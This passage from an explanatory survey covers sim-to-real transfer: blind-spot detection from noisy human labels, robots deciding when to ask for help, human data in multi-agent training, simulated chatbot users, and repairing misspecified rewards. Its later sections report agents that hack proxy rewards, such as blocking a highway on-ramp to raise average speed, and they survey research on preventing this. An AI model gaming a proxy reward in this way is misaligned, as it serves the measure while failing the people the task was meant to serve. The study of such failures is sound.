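The training data comes from a person who sees the full situation and judges the agent's actions. The agent can only store each judgement with its own observation, so the same observation may get both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. The researchers call this state representation noise. One "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe. If an ambulance is present in 2% of the situations that share an observation, there is a 36% chance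 of seeing none in 50 visits, and it takes about 150 visits to bring that chance below 5%.

Demonstrations add action mismatch noise. The person drives, and a program compares each action with the one the agent would have taken. It treats a difference as a sign of a blind spot, although both actions may be fine. For example, the driver might change lanes where the agent would have stayed in its lane.

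A majority vote handles these labels badly. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* explains that a majority vote would label the ambulance situation safe if the agent acted correctly nine times out of ten. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a popular 1979 method for combining the answers of unreliable labelers. It estimates the fraction of observations that are blind spots (α), how often blind spots are labeled "unacceptable" (u), and how often safe observations are labeled "unacceptable" (v).

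The algorithm first takes the average label of each observation as a guess at the truth. It calculates α, u and v from these guesses, uses them to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For an observation with k unacceptable and m acceptable labels, the revised guess is

P(blind spot) = αuᵏ(1 − u)ᵐ / [αuᵏ(1 − u)ᵐ + (1 − α)vᵏ(1 − v)ᵐ]

When the person judges the agent's actions directly, a safe observation never receives an "unacceptable" label, so v is 0 and a single such label raises the probability to 100%. If α is 0.2 and u is 0.1, ten acceptable labels in a row lower it only from 20% to 8%. With demonstrations, the algorithm also has to estimate v.

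The researchers then train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these results to predict blind spots in observations that nobody labelled. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by labelling everything safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until both classes are equally common. This makes the classifier flag too many observations, so they adjust the probability threshold for flagging until the fraction flagged in held-out data matches the fraction of blind spots that Dawid-Skene estimated. When deployed, the agent follows its simulator policy until the predicted probability passes the threshold, then asks a person for an action and carries it out.

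This threshold is set without weighing the harm of errors against the burden of requests, and the researchers suggest adjusting it when errors are worse. The probability is also the chance that an observation is a blind spot, which differs from the chance of an error on a particular visit. In the ambulance example, the observation is certainly a blind spot, but driving on is wrong only one time in fifty.

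### Tests in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games, using a modified version of each to stand in for the real world. The guidance came from a simulated labeler that had learned the modified game with all the relevant information. A strict labeler accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted everything except the more serious mistakes. They left for future work tests with people, who would react with a delay.

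In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen and the simulation rewards it for staying close to falling fruit. In the modified game, some of the fruit on the right side is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly underneath it, but it can't see which fruit is bad.

In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and earns a small reward for flying high. In the modified game, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them. The agent can't see what the pipes are made of. The table gives the FlappyBird results, with recovered shares calculated using the always-asking agent as the fully specified agent.

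| Source of the blind-spot model | Strict: reward | Strict: asks | Strict: share | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asks | Lenient: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0 | −316.17 | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 0.52 | −125.44 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 0.36 | −186.46 | 23% | 0.39 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 0.51 | −373.46 | 5% | −0.17 |
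| None, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 1 | 12.66 | 100% | 1 |

With corrections from the lenient labeler, the agent recovered more than half the loss while asking for help 14% of the time. It still scored far below the agent that always asked, so its model failed to identify many situations where acting alone lowered its score.

For Catcher, the researchers measured how well the classifier identified blind spots using the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. With a lenient labeler, the score on observations absent from the training data was 0.52 for corrections, 0.27 for demonstrations and 0.15 for reviewed demonstrations. Acceptability labels for randomly chosen states gave 0.70. People don't normally give feedback at random moments, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the labels are collected.

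### Situations the expert never reaches

In FlappyBird with a lenient labeler, reviewed demonstrations led to a lower reward than never asking for help, even though reviewing demonstrations should make them more useful. In the review, the labeler checks every difference between the demonstrated action and the agent's choice and removes the false alarms.

The expert flies low as it approaches a copper pipe. The agent would fly higher, and a lenient labeler accepts this at first, so the review marks these early observations as safe. The agent then keeps climbing without asking for help and enters a region the expert never visited, where the classifier has no examples of danger. Without the review, the early differences between the agent and the expert count as blind spots. These false alarms make the agent ask for help sooner, and the labeler keeps it low, away from the danger that is missing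 from the data.

This explains why the reviewed demonstrations failed to help, but not fully why the reward was lower than with no help. The occasional requests may have led the bird into states that its own policy handled badly. The difference could also be due to chance, since the FlappyBird results include no margin of error.

Corrections avoid much of this problem because the agent's own policy determines where it goes. But Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that the most dangerous states still receive no labels, because the labeler steers the agent away before it reaches them. If a later game of Catcher starts near one of these states, the model doesn't prompt the agent to ask for help.

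To fill this gap, the researchers used the recordings to estimate which observation follows which. They applied each "unacceptable" label to states a few steps later that the agent would probably have reached without the correction. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent continue into danger to collect the labels. However, this method may mark some safe states as blind spots, which leads to extra requests for help. Adding corrections to 250 labels from demonstrations improved both detection and reward.

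However, better detection doesn't always produce better behaviour. In another Catcher test, the researchers collected 50,000 labels from demonstrations. When the demonstrator always chose the best action, Dawid-Skene labelled only 48% of the observations correctly, but the agent asked 29% of the time and earned 44.9. When the demonstrator chose at random among acceptable actions, accuracy rose to 93%, but the agent asked only 15% of the time and earned −9.7.

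The varied demonstrations made blind spots easier to distinguish, but the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and set the threshold too high. Combining labels from both demonstrators raised the reward well above that of the varied labels alone. A third of the labels came from the optimal demonstrator and were used to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest came from the varied demonstrator.

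### When nothing visible signals the danger

The classifier can extend labels to new observations only if something visible tends to accompany the missing feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that it does. An agent that can't recognise ambulances may still notice a vehicle's size and colour, so it can learn to ask for help near large white vehicles. If these vehicles include every ambulance and appear in 10% of situations, the agent can catch every ambulance by asking for help in only those situations.

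If ambulances are equally likely in every situation the agent can distinguish, every observation is a blind spot and the model provides no basis for choosing when to ask for help. Either a person has to help in every situation, or the agent will make mistakes when ambulances appear.

Handing over control on a weak clue can do worse than always being cautious. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, mention a noisy feature that predicts 30% of ambulances and say that the agent could hand over control in those cases. With the costs used above, and ignoring the cost of requests, an agent that does this and otherwise drives on has an expected cost of 1.4, which recovers 30% of the loss. Always pulling over recovers 51%, so handing over would do better only if the feature predicted more than 51% of ambulances.

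The 2019 method deals mainly with a milder form of missing information. For example, the agent's sensors can detect ambulances, but the agent has learned to ignore that signal because the simulator had no ambulances. The human helper also has blind spots, because the demonstrations come from roads without large trucks. The method predicts the blind spots of both the agent and the helper, and gives control to whichever is less likely to be in one.

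To find what the agent is ignoring, a program fits a model to the person's actions and keeps the features that improve the model's predictions when added to those the agent already uses. When the person and the agent would act differently, the program marks a blind spot for the agent if one of these features is present and otherwise treats the difference as a human error.

In a simulated test on a three-lane highway, this approach did almost as well as a hand-over rule learned by trial and error in the test world. The trees were green in the agent's simulator but red in the test world. Without the feature selection, the system treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

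The sensors detect ambulances here, so more training could in principle teach the agent to pull over. The researchers chose to hand control to a person because learning where a policy fails can take much less data than learning what it should do instead.

### Robots that know when to ask

Sometimes the missing information is what the person wants. If someone tells a robot to put a block in the hole and there are two holes, the robot can't tell which one they mean. It can find out by asking a short question, but not by using a better simulator or camera.

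*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that chooses whether to act, ask a question or request a human takeover. A trained policy proposes several movements, and another model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, describes the outcomes in words and assigns each a probability based on how well it fits the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".

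These probabilities are often overconfident, so the researchers calibrate them with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They collect trial runs, label every correct option at each decision, and give each run a score:

score = 1 − the lowest probability given to any correct option during the run

If 90% of the runs score 0.7 or less, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The options kept will include all the correct ones throughout about 90% of new runs, apart from a small adjustment for the number of runs. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user to clarify. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and later trains a residual policy on that person's actions.

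Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over the same kind of system without calibration. The guarantee holds only for new runs that come from the same range of situations as the calibration runs, so it offers little protection against a hazard missing from the calibration data.

A request is also wasted if the person can't help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that decides when a tunnel-exploring robot should ask a remote operator for new waypoints. The policy learned from 134 simulated episodes, along with simulated interventions based on the behaviour of 27 people. It gains between 6 and 11 points for a request if the operator's help leads to new ground. It loses 1 point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway.

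The researchers compared this policy with a fixed rule that asks for help when the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or finds no new ground for 10 seconds. With the learned policy, the robot explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. The policy helped novices without making experts perform worse.

When a robot gets stuck in a tunnel, its own measurements clearly show the problem and there is usually still time to ask a person for help, but a car about to drive past an ambulance has no such warning.

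### Letting the operator see what comes next

If the robot can't tell that it needs help, a person has to notice in time. An operator who only watches the robot's current movement may not see a mistake until it has begun. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the operator a headset that shows the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. A 2025 method, Predictive Preference Learning, had already used such previews in simulated driving and robot tasks.

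In the 2026 system, called PHIL, the operator takes over when the planned path looks wrong. The policy keeps proposing movements during the takeover, and the system pairs each rejected proposal with the movements the robot actually made from that moment. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the actual movements over the rejected ones. The starting policies came from human demonstrations instead of a simulator.

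The researchers tested the trained robots without an operator. With five corrected runs per condition, PHIL's success rate averaged 70.3% and HG-DAgger's averaged 44.0% across four tasks with one type of policy. With another type, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8% across three tasks. HG-DAgger used ordinary corrections without a preview and imitated them directly, so the two methods differed in both data and training method.

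Further tests separated the two. The table gives average success rates for the first type of policy on the same four tasks, with the fewest starting demonstrations. Each average is over 100 trials.

| Training method | Ordinary corrections | Previewed corrections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected proposals | 31% | 54% | 12% |

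The preview made little difference when the policy imitated the corrections. It helped much more with preference training, but imitating a mixture of two previewed and three ordinary runs did almost as well as the full method. Ordinary corrections often show how to recover from a mistake, while previewed ones show how to avoid it, so the mixture may have covered more of the situations the robot would meet. Preference training on the same mixture failed almost completely.

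A preview would also let someone in the car that cannot recognize ambulances see when it was about to drive on, and that person could stop it each time. Training the car on those takeovers would not remove the need for the person, because the car still could not distinguish ambulances from other vehicles.

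## Simulated people and data from real ones

Many simulators have to include simulated people, such as other drivers, teammates or the users of a chatbot. Designers can write rules for these people, replay recordings of real ones, or train a model to imitate them. In self-play, as in Tartu, copies of the agent take the place of people, so designers don't have to describe human behaviour. This works well in chess but can fail when the agent has to cooperate.

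### Why self-play cannot choose a convention

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can learn a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent, and a person who plays worse only makes the game easier. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the paper's cooperative example, the agent heads for a shared outcome worth 8 points, but the human takes the wrong branch and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

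Even a partner who makes no mistakes can follow a different convention. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They score 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps right with probability p and meets a copy of itself has an expected score of

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 1 if the agent always keeps right and also if it always keeps left. Training pushes p towards one end or the other, depending on where it happened to start. If 90% of people keep right, the expected score with people is

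0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An agent that settled on keeping left succeeds with people 10% of the time. More self-play won't help, because the agent already has a perfect score with its copies. Very little human data is enough to correct it, since most people keep right in more than 99% of samples of five. An agent that has learned to keep right succeeds 90% of the time, the best it can do if it must choose a side in advance.

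If the agent can see which way the other person is stepping, it can adjust and pass almost everyone. It could learn this without human data if some of its simulated partners keep left and others keep right. Researchers have tried both human data and varied partners in the same video game.

### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In their version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model on half of the recordings by behavioural cloning. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent in the simulator, pairing it with copies of itself at first and gradually switching to the human model.

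The team then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agents trained with the human model scored higher than both kinds of agent trained without human data. In the other two, they scored about as high as the better of those two kinds. The overall advantage was statistically significant. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

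The advantage was smaller in tests with people than with a second cloned model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the cloned model could not do. A cloned model also behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent trained with one may have benefited from practising in more varied situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. The researchers thought this explanation for the advantage unlikely but could not rule it out.

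Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that training with varied simulated partners can prepare an agent to work with people, even without human data. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each one at the start of training, at half its final score, and at the end, which gave 96 partners ranging from beginners to experts. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to do the adapting.

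In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent tested, including one trained with a cloned human model. Participants also preferred this agent as a partner. The agent trained with the human model still did better than one trained by plain self-play, as it had in 2019.

With a cloned human as the test partner, teams averaged 10.6 deliveries when the agent had trained with all 96 partners, including the saved beginners, but only 4.7 when it had trained with just the 32 experts. The experts had started from different random values, so they too could have learned different conventions. Much of what self-play lacked was therefore practice with slow or clumsy partners, a problem that the corridor example leaves out.

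The comparison doesn't show that human data is unnecessary in general. The rival's human model learned from half the data in just five recorded games per kitchen, and a better model might have done better. The designers also had to put together the pool of partners by hand. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and that their method may produce poor partners if the reward function doesn't match how people approach the task. They also used some human data themselves, because the test partners that helped them choose agents for the study included a model trained to imitate human play.

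*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how cloned models and real players divided the cooking and deliveries in three kitchens, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on a population of simulated partners, fine-tunes it on a small amount of human play, and uses it to produce human-like partners for training.

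### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and need each other's help to win them. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can offer cooperation only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned this game by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

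DORA did better when it began with a policy that imitated people, but further self-play still led it away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept the human data in use throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is a policy cloned from human games and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's policy π departs from it. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

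τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. In the corridor, τ is 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. Among people who keep right 90% of the time, the expected scores are also 0.9 and 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the agent keeps right 99.8% of the time, so the human data selects the side and the reward strengthens the choice. The agent can also depart from a bad human habit. If an action that people choose only 10% of the time earns a full point more than the alternative, the agent chooses it 94% of the time.

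Diplodocus trained among simulated players with different values of λ. Some imitated people closely, while others gave more weight to their own score. Its own λ was low, so it could anticipate human-like play from others without copying human weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. The agent clearly played well among people, but Diplomacy rewards competition as well as cooperation, so the scores don't measure coordination alone.

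### Driving with and without recordings

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined reinforcement learning with imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Adding simple rewards reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. This comparison does not show how much human data would improve a system trained only on rewards.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the second effect in 2026, using self-play training with a penalty similar to the one in Diplodocus. They varied the amount of human driving data the penalty was based on. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios, run in traffic replayed from recordings, that had each kind of failure.

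| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. This recovered two-thirds of the loss caused by the incomplete specification on that measure, if a complete one would have prevented every at-fault collision. Thirty hours of data reduced them no further. With only ten minutes of data, the total number of collisions rose. With any amount of data, the agents left the road more often than with none.

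The remaining at-fault collisions were also less severe. The share with a speed change of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. One reason may be that the agents no longer hurried. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, and agents without human data finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for those with it. But in the 200 hardest scenarios, agents with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases.

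Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Gigaflow's policy without any recordings of human driving, but they wrote many driving conventions into the reward. The reward favours driving in the centre of the lane and penalises running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating harshly. The simulator gives each agent its own random weights for these terms. Each agent observes only its own weights, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights, and a few who drive against the traffic. This variety serves the same purpose as the pool of partners in Overcooked.

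This one policy outperformed the previous best on three driving benchmarks, each of which had its own specialised systems. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. On a test of realism, it scored 0.62 and beat several models trained on human driving. In Gigaflow itself, with every driver set to prioritise safety, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents.

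The last result comes from a test in which copies of the policy drive among other copies. In Waymax, the other vehicles follow paths that human drivers took, but a program controls their speed. Neither test shows how people would react to the policy.

Gigaflow's designers call its reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and describe the approach as labour-intensive. The driving conventions come from people whether designers write them into the reward or the system learns them from recordings.

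Simulated experience alone has not reproduced Gigaflow's result. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained agents for 100 billion steps with a simple reward and with one that added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Neither reward closed the performance gap between driving among copies of the agent and driving in rule-based traffic. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with closing it, though Gigaflow also trained for ten times as many steps. Sisask and colleagues' Tartu agents also had varied rewards but did not match Gigaflow's performance.

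Researchers still pursue both approaches. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties tie a policy to recorded behaviour and limit what it can discover. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together without human recordings, but gives each type its own physics, rewards and way of choosing goals.

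### Simulated users of language models

Language model assistants can also be trained with simulated people. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply, so the user is part of the transition function. Developers often have a second language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on a benchmark for assistants that use software tools. The simulators made the assistants look more successful than they were with real people, and gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction.

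That study measured how simulated users affect testing, while Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined their effect on training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model trained on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two other language models scored every conversation, and their average score was the reward.

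Practising with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people noticed no such improvement. In a study with 283 participants, each worked on a writing task for at least five turns and chose between replies from two anonymous assistants at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. The assistant trained with the data-based user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user.

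Human data therefore produced a gain with real users that plain role-play did not. The size of the remaining gap is unknown because the study did not train an assistant with real people, which would have shown what a complete specification could achieve.

More elaborate role-play also helped, at least on WildBench, a benchmark that is based on real conversations and uses other language models to judge the replies. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the simulated users different personalities raised this to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the data-based user. A larger, more capable role-playing model brought no significant further gain, but a larger data-based model did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas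 a larger model trained on human messages better captures the range of those messages.

Human data also helped more on some tasks than others. On WildBench, it helped most in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where the assistant has to find out what the user wants. The choice of simulated user made no significant difference in mathematics and programming. These tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on whether the assistant can solve the problem than on how the user behaves.

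## Incomplete reward functions and their repair from human preferences

A simulator can reproduce every road and car exactly and still train a bad policy, because the reward function may measure the wrong thing. Suppose 90 cars are driving on a highway and ten more want to join from an on-ramp. If the ten merge, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If they stop on the ramp, the other 90 can drive at 30, and the average speed of all 100 cars is

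(90 × 30 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 27

An agent rewarded for average speed scores higher by blocking the ramp, even though ten cars never arrive. At these speeds, blocking raises the reward as long as fewer than one car in six is stuck. Merging is better when measured by average travel time. Over 1.5 km, every car takes 60 seconds if the cars merge. If the ramp is blocked, 90 cars take 50 seconds and ten are still waiting when the simulation ends. If it ends after 300 seconds, the average is at least 75 seconds. The simulated physics is already correct, so improving it would not help.

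### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents that did this. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on a true reward they had never received.

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID task, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules each day. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

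| Task and true objective | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID: low health, economic and political costs | Penalises the health cost too little | No | No |
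| | Ignores the political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose: low health risk and treatment cost | Uses health risk alone | Yes | No |

Some of these proxies include the right things but give them the wrong weights. Others replace the objective with something that usually accompanies it, such as speed in place of short commutes. A proxy can also cover too small an area, so that an agent can improve its score by moving congestion outside that area.

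Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic task, small networks let the cars merge and slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. In the COVID task, the larger network tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection.

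Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

However, a more capable agent does not always do more harm. The proxy that penalised shooting rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible, and larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also score points. The faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most tasks, including ones where the agent went badly wrong. A designer who checked the proxy against the behaviour of a weak agent would therefore have seen little sign of a problem.

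### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers have defined reward hacking formally in more than one way. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare two of these definitions. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′ in a given set,

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

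where J is the expected return. On the highway, let π block the ramp and π′ merge. Average speed ranks π higher and commute time ranks it lower, so average speed is hackable. This is a strict standard. A single such pair is enough, even if no agent would ever learn either policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, starts instead from a reference policy, an existing and possibly mediocre way of doing the task. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the reference policy produces, or there would have been no reason to choose it. It counts as reward hacking when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Average speed meets both conditions if the reference policy drives like a person. Faster traffic means shorter commutes when cars merge normally, and the correlation breaks down only once an agent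 blocks the ramp.

### Staying close to a reference policy

This second definition suggests a remedy that needs no further human judgement. If the proxy reward is reliable near the reference policy, the agent can train on that reward minus a penalty for departing from the policy. The penalties that kept Diplodocus and the self-play drivers close to human behaviour have the same form.

Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. In a task with many steps, this can miss important differences between the policies. A car that differs from the reference car only in turning off at one junction will spend the rest of the journey on different roads. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted.

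They also prove how much the penalty protects. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with it. Moving away from the reference policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. This leaves

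true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a divergence of 1 from the reference policy guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If the agent needs a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound drops to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the agent has to stay closest to the reference policy when the correlation is weak.

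On reward-hacking tasks from Pan and colleagues' work, occupancy penalties led to higher true reward than action penalties in every environment. In some environments, action penalties were hard to tune because a setting that prevented hacking also allowed little improvement.

But a penalty of either kind does not change the proxy reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that such penalties work only if the reference policy or the proxy is already fairly good. If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent's behaviour poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, so there may be no penalty strength in between that gives near-optimal behaviour.

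### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to give less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several networks to estimate the return that follows each action. Where their estimates differ widely, the agent probably has too little experience. The method also measures how much several annotators' ratings of the same action vary. A filter then lowers the agent's score for an action as either kind of disagreement grows.

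Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents, with the largest reduction in small grid worlds. The method uses three synthetic annotators.

The method explicitly assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever disagreement is small. This assumption fails for average speed, because all the networks learn from the same speed measurements and, with enough experience, will agree that blocking the ramp yields a high reward. Annotators who share a mistaken view also agree with one another. Disagreement can therefore reveal uncertainty about a reward, but it can't reveal that the reward is consistently wrong.

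### What the simulator cannot score

Designers usually try to fix a consistently wrong reward function by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, notice unwanted behavior such as blocking the ramp, add a term to penalize it, and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this process can eventually work but is slow and depends on expertise in reinforcement learning that a doctor or public health official may not have.

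Each round of editing adds information the simulator could not have provided. A pandemic simulator can run a thousand lockdown policies and output the infections and level of restrictions for each, but it cannot show that the public would reject one of them unless someone has already written a formula for political cost. Running it longer only fits the policy more closely to the existing reward function. A person who looks at two of these runs may see at once which is unacceptable, even if they could not express political cost as a formula.

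Preferences can supply this judgement. In principle, they can replace the written reward, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. But the designers of the traffic task were right that fast traffic is usually good, and their written reward already reflects this. Learning the whole reward function from comparisons would mean paying people to teach the agent the same thing.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

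Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and learn only what to add to it. In their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the reward for a step from state s to state s′ with action a is

repaired reward = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a neural network that starts out contributing nothing. It plays the same role for the reward as a residual policy does for an action. Each round has four steps:

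- Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
- Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
- Ask which run is better in each pair made up of one run from each policy.
- Fit g again to all the preferences collected so far.

Comparing the agent with the reference policy exposes the fault in the proxy. Two runs in which the agent blocks the ramp look much the same, so choosing between them reveals little. But a run that blocks the ramp and one in which the cars merge differ in exactly the behavior that the proxy scores incorrectly.

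The method fits g using the Bradley-Terry model of choice, as Christiano and colleagues did. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between their returns. Suppose the proxy gives run A, with the blocked ramp, a return of 10 and run B, with the merging cars, a return of 6, but a person prefers B. The model's probability for this choice is e⁶ / (e¹⁰ + e⁶), or 0.018. If g adds −6 to run A, its return falls to 4 and the probability of this choice rises to 0.88.

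Adding 6 to run B would also give 0.88, since the difference between the runs is the same. The preference alone is not enough to tell whether the proxy overrated A or underrated B, but the choice of correction affects what the agent does next. If B gains 6 points, the agent learns to copy the reference policy, which may be mediocre. If A loses 6, the agent abandons the blocked ramp and looks for the behavior with the next-highest proxy reward, which may be better than anything the reference policy does.

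PBRR therefore trains g on a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

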